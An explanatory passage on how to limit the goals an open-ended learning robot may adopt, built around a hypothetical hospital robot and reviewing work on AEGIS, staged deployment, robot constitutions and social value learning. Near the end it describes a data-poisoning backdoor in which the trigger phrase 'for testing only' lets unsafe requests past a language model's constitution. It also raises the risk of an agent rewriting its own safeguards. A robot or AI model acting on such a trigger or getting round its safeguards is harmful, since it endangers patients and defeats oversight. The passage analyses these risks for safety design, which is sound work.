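Small harms mount up when a robot practises all night. If each attempt to move a trolley has one chance in 1,000 of knocking something over, then 100 attempts give a 9.5% chance of at least one accident (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). In a month of such nights, the hospital should expect about three. Harm can also build up without any accident, for instance if the robot leaves one more trolley in the same corridor each night until a bed can't get through. (Robots that reproduce would add another kind of build-up, because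 their offspring could inherit their faults.)

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* assesses whether a person could step in by comparing the time before an action takes effect with the time a competent person needs to review it. A robot rolling at half a metre per second towards a patient two metres away will reach the patient in four seconds. If a nurse needs twenty seconds to review each movement, nobody can approve it in time, and the hospital must either let the robot act without approval or keep it away from the patient.

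Being able to stop a robot is little use if nobody notices that something is wrong. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) scores three things from 0 to 1: how far the system decides for itself, how hard it is to override, and how slowly people would detect a failure. It takes the highest score as the overall level of automation, because a weakness in any one area is enough to allow harm. Suppose a manager approves the robot's plan for the night (0.5) and a stop button is within easy reach (0.2), but nobody checks on the robot until morning (0.9). The overall score is 0.9, whereas an average of 0.53 would hide the slow detection.

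The last question matters because the easiest limits can be wasteful. Nguyen, Ghani and colleagues warn that no-go zones around everything fragile would leave a household robot with little room to work. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has a method for settling such trade-offs. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* divides risks into those that are unacceptable, those that are broadly acceptable, and those in between, which are tolerable only if they are as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). HSE takes the meaning of that phrase from a court case about securing the roof and sides of a mine road, in which the judges weighed the risk against the measures needed to remove it.

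The hospital can use the same division to decide whether to limit the robot. If the robot could cause severe, irreversible harm and nothing would reliably prevent that in time, it should not have the choice, however useful the choice might be. If the worst outcome is slight and easy to put right, the robot needs no limit. Between those extremes, the hospital should adopt every limit whose drawbacks are reasonable for the risk it removes.

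### Choosing rocks on Mars

NASA's Mars rovers show how much freedom a robot can have when nobody is nearby. Scientists on Earth normally send a rover its commands once per Martian day. After it drives somewhere new, they have not yet seen the rocks there, so hours of daylight can go to waste. The AEGIS software (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science) uses this time. It takes a picture, finds the outlines of rocks, discards unsuitable ones, and ranks the rest by criteria such as size, brightness and distance. The rover then fires a laser at the best candidate to find out what it is made of. Scientists set the criteria, so AEGIS does not decide for itself what makes a good target.

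The AEGIS software on the Curiosity rover chooses targets well. *AEGIS autonomous targeting for ChemCam on Mars Science Laboratory* (2017) reports that over 2.5 kilometres of new ground, the software picked the most desired material more than 93% of the time. Pointing the instrument without it would have succeeded about 24% of the time. According to NASA JPL, which developed the system, the rate stayed above 86% over the first four years. By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had selected 596 targets for Curiosity and 293 for a second rover, Perseverance, and both still use it. *AEGIS Autonomous Targeting for the SuperCam Instrument* (Francis, Estlin and colleagues, 2024) describes a drive of 2.44 kilometres during which Perseverance measured 112 targets, 56 of them chosen by the software.

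Nobody can step in while AEGIS is working, because signals take too long to reach Mars. A laser powerful enough to turn rock into plasma would be unacceptable in a hospital if nobody could intervene, but there are no bystanders on Mars, and a poor choice usually wastes only one observation. The software sometimes picks loose soil instead of rock, for example, but the scientists occasionally want soil measurements anyway. An error rate of 7% is excellent there, but a robot that made 20 choices a night beside sleeping patients would make about ten mistakes a week at that rate.

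Even on Mars, engineers restricted the choices that could do lasting damage. Pointing the Perseverance rover's laser instrument too close to the sun could ruin it, and the laser could hit the rover. AEGIS, the software that picks targets, rejects any in those directions, and the rover's own software checks every command again and refuses unsafe ones. NASA JPL reports that this second check has never refused an AEGIS command. The team also introduced AEGIS gradually, testing it from March 2022, releasing a basic version that May, and letting scientists adjust its targeting criteria from February 2023.

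### Why full alignment is out of reach

The rover's engineers could list everything the laser might damage, but the builders of an open-ended learning robot can't make such a list for a hospital. Some researchers therefore prefer value alignment, which means giving the robot human values and relying on them in situations nobody foresaw. Van Lier and colleagues argue that value alignment can never be complete.

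They consider two ways of doing it. One is to build a machine that is itself a moral agent, able to tell right from wrong and choose accordingly. They doubt that anyone knows how to do this, since it may require something like consciousness, and they question whether anyone should. Such a machine might also arrive at values that differ from ours. The more common approach is to encode or teach a set of values, which faces four difficulties:

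- Who chooses the values. Not everyone can take part, so someone has to decide for others. Night nurses, managers and patients may disagree about whether a robot should move around a ward at 3 a.m.
- Which values to choose. A short list, such as "keep patients safe", leaves a lot open to interpretation. A longer one that adds privacy, quiet and speed contains conflicts.
- Values change. Patients might welcome a robot's camera one year and object to it a few years later.
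- Whether the robot can learn them. Values come with background assumptions and exceptions. A robot should leave patients' bags alone, except perhaps when one is blocking the way of the resuscitation team.

Van Lier and colleagues conclude that full alignment is impossible in theory as well as in practice, but the difficulties don't all support this equally. Disagreement over who chooses and what to choose shows that "fully aligned" has no single meaning, but it doesn't show that a robot will hurt anyone. Nurses and managers who disagree about night-time noise would still agree that the robot must not pull out a drip. The last difficulty is stronger evidence that harmful incidents will continue, because a robot can get an exception wrong even when everyone agrees on it.

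They also argue that moving a robot closer to human values doesn't necessarily make it acceptable. A robot could do what the staff wanted in 999 cases out of 1,000 and disconnect a ventilator in the other one. This point doesn't depend on the claim of impossibility, and it is more useful for deciding on limits.

### When the remaining risk is acceptable

Van Lier and colleagues propose asking under what conditions an incident of misalignment would be acceptable. They compare the problem to building a playground. Children will fall whatever the designer does, so the designer keeps the equipment low, puts soft ground under it and removes sharp edges. Residual risk is the potential for harm that remains after such protective measures. It exists before anything goes wrong, so a year without accidents doesn't show that it is small.

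They call residual risk acceptable if it meets three conditions. First, it must be limited, with credible bounds on the harm. Setting these bounds means considering likelihood and severity, but also how many people the robot could harm, how vulnerable they are, how long the effects would last, what resources the robot has, and whether minor risks could build up. Second, the risk must be justified, which depends on who bears it, who has the power to accept it, and who can get protection or compensation. People may put up with a technology only because they know little about it or have no alternative, so their acceptance doesn't make it ethically acceptable. Third, the assessment must be open to revision. For example, playground equipment that was once safe has burned children as summers have become hotter.

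The condition that risk be limited seems to clash with the claim that designers can't assign probabilities to what a learning robot will do. One solution is to limit the severity of harm instead of its likelihood. Nobody can predict how often the hospital robot will push something, but giving it motors that can exert only a gentle force limits the harm any push can do.

*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) offers a way to check whether a risk is justified, which could otherwise easily become a matter of opinion. Safety engineers already write assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system such as an aircraft will be acceptably safe. The paper extends this method to ethics and applies it to an imaginary robot taxi service. *Ethics in conversation* (2023) uses the same pattern for AI voice agents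 in healthcare. To support its overall claim, an ethics case that follows the pattern must show that benefits, tolerable risks and tolerable constraints on people's autonomy are fairly distributed. A hospital that wrote such a case for night practice would have to admit that it saves money on engineers' visits while sleeping patients carry much of the risk, and then name something those patients gain.

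### How far robots resemble animals

People can limit a risk only if they can anticipate it, which is why van Lier and colleagues compare robots with animals. Nobody has aligned a dog with human values, but people choose gates and leads, and adjust their own behaviour, to suit what the dog can and can't do. People are responsible for avoiding harm, so the animal doesn't need to understand morality.

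In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Deborah Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) argue that comparing robots to animals is misleading, including for legal liability. They say an owner can only train an animal that nature produced, whereas manufacturers create the whole robot. *Are robots like animals?* (2019), a reply on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, argues that breeders have shaped domestic animals too, and that no single person fully understands a modern robot.

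The post also gives the example of José Delgado, a neuroscientist who once stopped a charging bull by radio, using electrodes he had implanted in its brain. The post suggests that owners don't do this to their dogs mainly because it would be cruel. That reason doesn't apply to robots unless they can suffer, so a hospital can insist on a remote stop for its robot that nobody would demand for a dog.

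The comparison between the hospital robot and a dog is weakest on learning. People have had thousands of years to find out what dogs do, and unlike a dog, the robot can acquire a new ability overnight. Its body and surroundings are therefore a better guide to what it might do than its past behavior.

### Four stages from the laboratory to the home

Van Lier and colleagues turn these ideas into four stages, which they treat as a social experiment that people can adjust or stop at each stage.

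In system alignment, which comes first, developers make the robot reliable, test it, and record what they still don't know about it. They also make its appearance match its abilities, for example by removing eyes that can't see. A bystander might misjudge where the Atlas humanoid robot will move, because it looks human but can stand up in ways no person could. If gaps in their knowledge leave too much risk, the developers have to test more, add safeguards, narrow the conditions of use or keep the robot out of service.

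During context alignment, a group of experts, including people who know the work, regulators and ethicists, decides whether the robot suits a particular place and role. They use the developers' records to list what could go wrong and judge how likely and how severe each incident would be. They then rate the risk as acceptable, unacceptable, or acceptable if reduced. They may recommend changing the building to suit the robot, but only if the robot is the preferred option for a job worth doing. If a person does the job better, the robot goes back to its developers, and staff don't have to rearrange their work around it.

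Normative alignment takes place inside an organisation such as a museum, school or hospital. The robot starts in a small area, and that area grows as the robot proves itself. At each step, the people affected set the norms for its behaviour, and the organisation decides who supervises it. They phase out behaviour that helps some people at the expense of others. The result is what van Lier and colleagues call an authorised envelope, the range of behaviour the robot may learn from then on.

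Individual alignment lets people use the robot at home, where it adapts to its owner within set limits. The rules would resemble those for pets, where anyone can keep a hamster but some animals require a licence. A team could remove a malfunctioning robot, insurance could compensate its victims, and an owner who misused a robot could lose the right to keep it.

The sequence gives people several chances to stop the deployment before a robot reaches a private home. But it relies on records that will soon be out of date if the robot's learning is open-ended, because a list of abilities from the first stage won't include what the robot learns in the third. The envelope is supposed to solve this by restricting what the robot can learn, but the paper doesn't explain how to build one that reliably does so. Later stages also aren't always more dangerous than earlier ones. Van Lier and colleagues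 put hospitals before homes because organisations can supervise a robot better, but a patient on a drip is more vulnerable than most people at home.

They acknowledge that they haven't settled who would oversee the stages or what legislation would make anyone follow them. This is a serious gap, because a hospital that bought a robot to save money would be a poor judge of whether its patients should bear the risk, and an expert group paid by the manufacturer would have a similar conflict of interest. European law already requires providers of high-risk AI systems to judge residual risk acceptable, but van Lier and colleagues note that it doesn't fully specify how to reach that judgment. Companies can ignore the framework until someone independent has the authority to send a robot back a stage.

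### The case for not building some machines

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, would rule out the highest of five levels of autonomy. They write mainly about software agents that run on language models. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Further up, the model chooses among functions that people wrote. At the highest level, which they call fully autonomous, it writes and runs new code.

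"Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed" examines how more autonomy would affect 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. It concludes that risk rises as people give up control, and it finds no clear benefit of full autonomy to set against the harms. It favors semi-autonomous systems, over which people keep some control. It cites a night in 1980 when computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and war was averted because people compared one warning system with another.

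Mitchell and colleagues argue that individually safe actions can be harmful in combination, and that a machine that writes its own code might create a way around its safeguards. Both arguments apply directly to robots. Because they drew on research, product descriptions and news reports rather than accident records, they explain how risk could grow with autonomy but don't measure the growth.

Their dividing line also works poorly for robots that set their own goals. The system built by Zhang and colleagues writes and runs control programs, so it arguably belongs at the forbidden level, although it operated only in simulation. H-GRAIL discovers goals on a physical robot but writes no code, so the ban would not cover it. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) draws the line at systems that develop their own objectives, which fits robots better. But it defines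 full autonomy as developing objectives without responsible human oversight and leaves developers to decide what oversight should consist of, so its demand is closer to a limit than a ban.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers the best reply to prohibition. It argues that autonomy is a design decision, separate from what a system is able to do. It describes a single agent, whose tools include running code, at five levels of autonomy, with the user acting as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. Similarly, a hospital could have its robot submit a practice plan for a manager to approve each evening, without removing any of its skills. AEGIS suggests that the right level of autonomy also depends on the robot's surroundings, because freedom that is sensible on Mars would be reckless on a hospital ward.

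Mitchell and colleagues could answer that approval works only if the machine can't change the approval step. That justifies a narrower ban, covering only robots that can rewrite their own safeguards. Banning robots that choose their final goals would also sacrifice little at present, since no working robot does so.

Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, considers decisions in which neither option is better but the two aren't equal. Suppose a hospital manager can't decide between more night practice for the robot and more quiet for patients. If the two were equal in value, adding ten minutes of practice would make the first option better. If the manager still can't decide, the options are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale ranks them. Current AI agents are built to optimise, so they assign weights and don't recognise that the choice is hard. Wang argues that an agent would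 have to modify its own objectives to resolve such a choice rather than pick arbitrarily, and that the trade-offs of allowing this are unclear. Wang also argues that referring the choice to a person won't work in many settings. It works for night practice, though, because the robot can wait until morning for an answer.

### Whether to accept human-like failures

Rolf and Crook sound more permissive, writing that we may have to accept "human-comparable flaws" if robots ever match people in autonomy and adaptability. They argue that designers can't write ethical rules for goals they haven't foreseen, that simple rules fail when every option does some harm, and that the rules in longer lists conflict with each other. They therefore want people's reactions to shape a robot's values. But people learn their values that way too, and it doesn't make them reliably good. Rolf and Crook cite Stanley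 Milgram's experiments, in which ordinary people obeyed instructions to give what they believed were painful electric shocks. Similarly, if the night staff habitually prop open a fire door and thank the hospital robot for helping, it will learn that propping open fire doors is good.

Rolf and Crook say they are not arguing for such machines to be built. Their warning is reasonable, but hospitals already guard against human flaws. They lock up dangerous drugs, have a second person check certain doses, and suspend staff who put patients at risk. A robot with human-like failings would need at least as many restrictions. It might need more, because a manufacturer could copy one robot's bad habit to every robot of the same model, whereas a nurse's bad habit spreads more slowly. Rolf and Crook are right that no list of rules will cover every goal, which is a good reason to include some limits that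 work without anyone predicting the goal, such as a cap on speed.

### The hospital robot in three places

Suppose the hospital is considering three places for night practice: a locked training room with old furniture, the main corridor and a ward. The robot and its skills are the same in all three.

| | Training room | Corridor at night | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could choose | Anything the furniture allows | Routes, trolleys, doors | Routes, bags, drawers, bedside equipment |
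| Who would bear the harm | Nobody, while the door is locked | Hurrying staff, occasionally a confused patient | Sleeping patients, some on drips |
| Severe or irreversible harm | Unlikely, apart from a battery fire | A bad fall, a blocked fire exit | A dislodged drip, lost privacy |
| Small harms that add up | Worn-out furniture | Misplaced trolleys | Broken sleep |
| Could a person step in? | Seldom necessary | Often too late | Often too late |
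| Cost of a strict limit | High | Moderate | Very low |
| Decision | Free choice of practice goals | Practice within limits | No self-set goals |

The robot can practise whatever it chooses in the training room because the hospital has removed the scalpels and staff cut the power before they go in. A battery fire could spread beyond the room, so the robot must not control the battery's protective circuit, much as the rover keeps its laser away from the sun whichever target AEGIS selects. The robot keeps its new skills when it leaves the room, so someone should review them before it may use them elsewhere.

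In the corridor, the robot should slow down and stop by itself whenever someone approaches. If it moves at half a metre per second and detects a person three metres away, they will meet in six seconds, and a guard watching several screens might need thirty to respond. If people are in the corridor for a tenth of the night, the robot loses a tenth of its practice time. Nobody might notice a blocked fire door until there was a fire, so the hospital should exclude doors from practice altogether and have the robot return every trolley before the session ends.

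On the ward, the robot should deliver what the nurses request and not practise. It can still choose its own route, at low speed, but it may not set its own goals. Patients there can't easily move out of the way and have not agreed to take part in its training. The hospital would lose almost nothing by protecting them, because the robot can learn to open bags in the training room, using bags that belong to nobody. The engineer therefore doesn't need to find out whose bag was in the photograph before ending practice on the ward.

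The hospital should answer the six questions again whenever the robot gains a skill, moves to a new area or meets a different group of people. The decision about the training room, for example, depends on a locked door. If the robot learns to turn a key, that decision no longer holds.

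## Limiting the goals a robot can adopt

A hospital might let its robot practise in the corridor at night but require it to leave the doors alone. The earliest place to enforce this rule is the software that chooses the robot's goals. If the robot never adopts the goal of moving a door, there is less need for a later safeguard to stop its arm before it reaches the handle. Designers can keep unwanted goals out by telling the robot what people want from it, by screening each proposed goal against written rules, or by letting the robot learn from people's reactions. Any of these methods can either rule a goal out or only make it less attractive, in which case the robot may still adopt it.

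### Steering and prohibition

Steering makes a robot more likely to choose some goals than others, while prohibition removes a goal from the choice altogether. An engineer worried about the robot opening patients' bags might try steering first. The robot divides its practice time in proportion to recent progress. Over the past week, its success rate rose by 5 percentage points at carrying a tray, 30 at opening a bag and 0 at docking with its charger, so bags would get 30/35 of the practice, or about 86%. If the engineer multiplies the gain for trays by 1 and the gain for bags by 0.1, the weighted gains are 5 and 3, and bags still get 3/8 of the practice, or about 38%. Cutting the weight on bags by 90% therefore cuts practice with them by only a little more than half.

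| Weight on opening bags | Share of practice spent on bags | Share once the robot has mastered the tray |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 38% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 100% |
| 0 | 0% | 0% |

The last column assumes that the robot is still getting better at opening bags and at nothing else. The weight only sets how opening bags compares with other skills, so when the robot stops improving at the other skills, even a tiny weight leaves opening bags as the best thing to practise. The effect also depends on the practice rule. If the robot chose skills by one minus their success rate, a weight of 0.1 would cut opening bags to 7% of practice, and under the 4*r*(1 − *r*) rule it would cut it to 10%.

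A weight of 0 removes bags from the calculation, but the engineer has to check how the rest of the program handles the zero. Once the robot has mastered the tray, every weighted gain is 0, so the gains give the program no basis for choosing a skill. If it then picks at random among the three stored skills, the robot will spend a third of its time on bags. The arm built by Fang and colleagues gives every task a small minimum weight, which would also return bags to the calculation if the program applied it last.

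A robot may also adopt a prohibited goal as a sub-goal of another goal. In an early version of the mechanism that H-GRAIL uses to order its goals, each goal passed 30% of its value back to the step before it. If fetching a cup had a value of 20 and the cup was inside a bag, opening the bag would gain a value of 6, more than the tray's 5. To prohibit bag-opening properly, the engineer must delete the goal from the robot's store, block it as a sub-goal, and stop the software from storing it again the next time a bag falls open.

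Steering is good enough when the worst result is wasted time, but it's a poor choice when even one attempt would be unacceptable. A robot that makes 100 practice attempts a night and spends 6% of them on bags will still try to open six bags a night.

### From a purpose to a goal

Baldassarre and colleagues have worked out in some detail how people's wishes could direct a robot that finds its own goals. They start from the purpose, which is what designers or users want the robot to do, learn or avoid. A purpose isn't tied to a particular place, so "Keep the linen in order" applies equally to a storeroom, a laundry and a ward.

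The robot has its own internal version of what people want, made up of needs and missions. Designers build in the needs, such as keeping the battery charged or avoiding obstacles, before the robot starts work. The robot acquires missions while it works, either by learning them from instructions or demonstrations or by generating them to help with an existing need or mission. It then has to turn each need or mission into goals that fit its surroundings. In the storeroom, for example, keeping the linen in order might become the goal of parking four trolleys along the back wall.

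The framework defines these terms using sets:

- A purpose *P* is the set of ideas that a person cares about one way or the other. If *u*(*e*) is the utility the person attaches to an idea *e*, then *P* contains every *e* for which *u*(*e*) ≠ 0. Utility is positive for what the person wants and negative for what the robot should avoid.
- A goal *G* is the set of observations that count as examples of the purpose in one place. If *f* translates an observation *o* into an idea, *G* contains every *o* for which *f*(*o*) is in *P*. Each observation takes on the utility of its idea.
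- A state-goal is the set of actual states of the world that would produce those observations.
- The robot is aligned with a person on some purpose when the robot's state-goal and the person's are the same.

The last definition compares states of the world because people and robots observe different things. Suppose the staff want the robot to sort lost property. A nurse knows that the brown bag under bed 4 belongs to the patient in the bed, while the robot's camera records only a brown bag on the floor. The nurse and the robot may describe the purpose in the same words, so comparing the words wouldn't reveal that the robot's state-goal includes a state in which the patient's bag has been emptied and the nurse's doesn't.

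Baldassarre and colleagues call the task of matching missions to people's purposes the alignment problem, and describe three approaches. Designers can hardwire a purpose, but they may describe it wrongly. People can state it in ordinary language, which is ambiguous. Or the robot can work it out from examples, including goals it has discovered and a person has approved, but this takes up people's time and a few examples may not be enough to generalise from. A separate difficulty, the grounding problem, is turning an abstract purpose into goals for one place, where a robot with the right mission about linen could still fail to recognise a pillowcase.

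Someone who needs a blood sample delivered only needs the robot to reliably reach one state that counts as delivery, but someone who will choose the exact task later wants it to be able to reach every state that fits the same purpose. In the second case, the framework scores the robot on its average competence over all the observations that belong to the goal. If the linen purpose covered four arrangements, and the robot managed them 90%, 80%, 70% and 40% of the time, it would score 70%.

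This improves on the formula that rewards a robot for being able to do anything possible in its surroundings, because opening bags no longer raises the score, but it doesn't lower the score either. A robot that learned all four linen arrangements and how to open bags would get the same 70%. To discourage bag-opening, someone has to anticipate it and add a purpose with negative utility.

### When purposes compete

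A robot with several purposes needs a way to choose between them, which Baldassarre and colleagues call arbitration. One option is to multiply each purpose's utility by its priority and add up the results. Suppose that fetching a trolley from beside a ward has a utility of 1 and a priority of 5, and that waking a patient has a utility of −1 and a priority of 3. If fetching the trolley would wake a patient, the total is 5 − 3 = 2. Staying put scores 0, so the robot fetches the trolley.

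A fixed hierarchy would give a different answer, because the robot would first rule out options that wake patients and consider trolleys only among those that remained. The hierarchy prohibits waking patients, whereas the weighted sum only steers the robot away from it, since enough benefit can outweigh any harm. But if not disturbing patients always came first, the robot might refuse to carry an urgent blood sample past an open ward door. The hospital would have to decide which purposes deserve such priority, and probably few do.

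In the framework, the robot can also choose by chance between two purposes it can't pursue together, with the odds favouring the higher score. A purpose's score is its priority × utility, and the probability of choosing it is proportional to *e* (about 2.718) raised to the power *β* × score, where *β* sets how strongly the robot favours high scores. With *β* = 1, a delivery scoring 5 and a recharge scoring 2 would have probabilities of about 95% and 5%. Because no option's probability is ever exactly zero, the formula is useful for exploring, but a hospital shouldn't use it to keep a robot away from something dangerous.

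Baldassarre and colleagues use an invented scenario to illustrate how a user might adjust these settings. A robot has a built-in need to recharge, with a priority of 2, and a mission to visit people during the day, with a priority of 10. It visits people so often that it risks running out of power, and one night it passes close to someone who is asleep. The user lowers the mission's priority to 5 and gives night visits a negative utility. The robot then recharges when it needs to and stays away from people at night. Because the scenario is invented, it isn't evidence that the framework works, but in it the user notices the missing rule only after the robot has gone near a sleeping person.

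### Experiments with purposes

Cartoni, Cioccolini and Baldassarre (2025), in *Focusing Robot Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning Through Users' Purposes*, tested a simple version of the idea on a simulated robot arm. The arm stood on a table with a red, a green and a blue cube and two boxes. A user stated a purpose aloud, such as "learn to manipulate blue objects". Software turned the speech into text, another program listed the objects in view, and a language model picked the relevant ones. The arm then started exploring near a relevant object. Its reward had three equal parts: one for experiences that its internal models disagreed about, one for coming within 15 centimetres of the chosen object, and one for lifting that object by at least 5 centimetres.

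The team tested the arm on 24 goals it had not been given during training, including reaching for the blue or green cube, pushing it, and putting it in a box. With a purpose, the arm did better on the matching cube than two systems that explored without one. It also learned to put the cube in a box, which the other two never began to learn. It did somewhat worse on tasks unrelated to the purpose. There were only three training runs for each purpose, and the reward for lifting probably helped a good deal with the boxes. But the arm spent its effort on what the user cared about, as steering should make it do, while a third of its reward still came from novelty of any kind.

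The hospital robot would often have to recognise a useful goal that nobody had named. To address this, *Purpose-driven Open-Ended Learning* (Morelli, Romero and colleagues, 2025) adds a bias to H-GRAIL, the architecture that Romero and colleagues had tested on a physical arm. The bias encourages the robot to explore goals that share features with states the user has already rewarded, even if those goals have never earned a reward themselves. In a simulated grid and on a real robot, the biased version collected more of the rewards users cared about than the version driven by curiosity alone. The advantage was greatest where there were many distracting goals. The robot could still discover things for itself.

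Resemblance to a rewarded task can mislead the robot, though. Suppose staff reward the hospital robot for emptying linen sacks. A patient's cloth bag is also soft, closes at the top and has clothes inside, so the robot could try to empty that too. The bias that keeps it from spending the night on light switches could lead it to the bag sooner than curiosity would have.

Cerdas-Vargas, Romero and Duro (2026), in *From Language to Drives*, concentrated on an earlier step, turning what a person says into something that can direct learning. Their system uses three language models in sequence:

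1. The first model asks the user questions until the user agrees that it has understood the purpose. It can also use a picture of the intended result.
2. The second model breaks the purpose into missions, each with a weight for its importance.
3. The third model writes a drive for each mission. A drive is a formula that measures how urgently the mission needs attention, and it should fall to zero only when the robot has completed the mission.

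One purpose was to arrange apples by colour, with the red apple on the right side of a table. If *x* is the red apple's position from left to right, the drive is the larger of 0 and 0.5 − *x*. An apple at 0.2 produces a drive of 0.3. Once the apple reaches 0.5, the drive is 0 and the robot has no more reason to move it. An engineer can tell from this formula what the robot will try to do, which is much harder with a neural network that turns spoken commands directly into movement.

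Reading the list also reveals problems. One drive is for having the green apple in the robot's hand, and it is zero only while the robot is holding the apple. When the robot puts the apple down in the correct place, the drive rises again. Unless the rest of the software retires finished missions, the robot then has a reason to pick the apple back up.

The team tested the system on three purposes: arranging the apples, sorting cylinders into baskets by colour, and stacking cylinders by size. They wrote 15 vague requests for each, such as "Sort the cylinders on the table", and measured how close the system's understanding was to a full written description, on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (same meaning). The vague requests themselves scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Pictures raised the score when nobody answered the system's questions, but only conversation produced consistently high scores on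 all three purposes. Conversations averaged three rounds with a picture and four and a half without one, though some without a picture took as many as eleven.

Even after conversation, 6 of the 15 sets of drives for stacking were invalid, according to an expert who checked them. Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues trace most of these failures to remaining ambiguity in the description. They also found that repeating the translation gave essentially the same drives when a purpose was clear, but often gave different ones when it was ambiguous. A hospital could therefore have the software translate each new purpose five times and ask the user another question whenever the results differed.

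The complete system then ran on a robot, in simulation and on physical hardware. The robot's purpose was to put a red cylinder in a box, and to press a green button if the cylinder was out of reach. Over ten runs of 50 trials each, the robot settled into completing the task in three or four steps, close to the minimum possible. This is good evidence that a robot can act on drives written by a language model. It is weaker evidence about limits, because every purpose in the study was something for the robot to do rather than avoid. The first model can reject a purpose, but on the grounds that the robot can't achieve it. None of the tests involved a purpose that the robot could achieve but shouldn't.

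### Rules that screen proposed tasks

Written rules can deal with that case directly. Google DeepMind's *AutoRT* (2024) was an early attempt to use them on a large scale. A model that processes images and text described what each robot could see, and a language model proposed tasks based on the description. The system directed more than 20 robots in several buildings and collected 77,000 attempts, some made by the robots on their own and others by people using remote control.

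The language model's instructions included a list of rules called a "robot constitution". Some rules were based on Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with the law against injuring people. Other, more practical rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals or sharp objects, or that needed more than one arm. After proposing tasks, the model checked them against the rules and sorted them into those the robot could try alone, those that needed a person's help and those to reject.

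*AutoRT* collected significantly more varied data than earlier robot datasets, and its language model could adjust the tasks it proposed to people's preferences. So screening by rules is practical for a fleet of robots choosing tasks in places they have never seen. But a large number of completed attempts doesn't show how often the rules would allow a harmful task on a hospital ward, where there are more ways to do harm than in an office.

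Google DeepMind later introduced a benchmark for that kind of judgment, ASIMOV, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). It tests whether models can judge if actions in described or pictured situations are desirable. Some of the situations came from hospital reports of real injuries. The researchers also had models write constitutions from such cases and amend the rules to allow for exceptions. With the best of these constitutions, a model's judgments matched people's 84.3% of the time, better than with human-written constitutions or none.

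That result favours letting a model draft the rules, but almost one judgment in six was still wrong. If the hospital robot proposed 20 goals a night, equally accurate screening would misjudge about three of them. Some of those mistakes would be refusals of harmless goals. The hospital would need to know how many were approvals of harmful ones, which a single agreement figure doesn't show.

Rules also have to fit the way a robot stores its goals. A language model can compare the sentence "open the drawer" with a list of rules, so screening suits a system like the one Zhang and colleagues built, whose practice tasks start out as language. H-GRAIL stores a goal as an image of a change, which another model would have to describe before the goal could be compared with the rules. A rule against touching patients' belongings would then work only if the description included, for example, that a bag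 in the image belongs to a patient.

More recent work suggests that interpretation is the weak point. *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety* (Tsai, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) discusses 30 trials of CORE, a system that works out rules from camera images and keeps a four-legged robot out of unsafe areas. The robot respected boundaries that were drawn correctly, and the remaining failures came from misunderstanding the scene or drawing the boundary in the wrong place.

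Someone could also tamper with how the language model interprets the constitution. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that a robot built on a language model may inherit hidden flaws from the model's training text. If an attacker had planted enough examples pairing the words "for testing only" with unsafe instructions, adding those words to a request might get it past the constitution. A prohibition that depends on a language model's judgment is therefore less absolute than it looks, and the hospital would do better to rule out the robot's most dangerous goals in ordinary code.

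### Learning from people's reactions

Rolf and Crook point out that fixed rules also tend to reflect the preferences of the designers rather than those of the people who live with the robot. They propose a social value system instead, in which people's reactions help determine which goals the robot treats as worth pursuing.

The robot has self-centred motivators, such as avoiding damage, keeping itself running and intrinsic motivation, and social ones, such as empathy, obedience and a need for acceptance. It adjusts the social ones through its dealings with people. From all of these motivators, it learns to predict how much reward a situation will eventually bring. When it has nothing to do, it looks for the situation with the highest predicted value and adopts it as a goal if the value is high enough. It evaluates instructions in the same way. Obedience adds to the value of doing what someone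 asks, but expected disapproval can outweigh it, so the robot could agree to collect cash from a bank but refuse to steal it.

Suppose a nurse asks the hospital robot to fetch a phone from a patient's bag. The robot adds 3 to the value of the goal for obedience and 2 for the nurse's likely thanks, then subtracts 6 for the patient's likely anger. The total is −1, so the robot declines. If the patient had asked for the phone, there would be no anger to subtract and the robot would fetch it. The system's main attraction is that it takes into account who wants what, whereas a rule against opening bags would wrongly stop the robot from fetching the phone for the patient.

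However, the robot can only learn from reactions it observes. If it has opened bags only while their owners were asleep, it has never seen anyone get angry. The total for the nurse's request is then 5, and the robot opens the bag. The patients who most need protection are often the least able to react, whereas the staff who want something done are awake and ready to thank the robot. The robot also usually has to do something wrong before anyone disapproves, which may be tolerable when it misplaces a trolley but not when it disconnects a drip.

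Rolf and Crook themselves object that the robot could learn people's faults. Besides Milgram's experiments, they cite the Stanford prison experiment, in which students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners. (Critics have since attacked that study's methods.) The danger is greatest where a whole group approves of something harmful, because the robot will then see no disapproval to learn from.

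The proposed system is a design, not a working robot, so there are no results to weigh against these objections. It looks promising as a way of choosing among acceptable goals. For example, it could teach the robot which staff like the linen trolleys near the door and which prefer them out of sight. But it shouldn't be used to decide whether a goal is acceptable, and a hospital that used it would still need prohibitions that no amount of approval could override.

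### What limits on goals miss

All of these methods can fail if the robot misreads a purpose. Suppose the night manager tells the hospital robot to "help keep the corridor clear". The manager means trolleys, but a patient has left a walking frame outside a bathroom, and the robot might move that to a storeroom too. Conversation would help, as it did for Cerdas-Vargas and colleagues, but only if the robot asks about the right thing. A manager who says yes to "You want nothing left standing in the corridor?" has approved moving the walking frame without thinking of it. It would be safer for the robot to show the manager pictures of the objects it intends to move, because the two can agree on the words while having different outcomes in mind.

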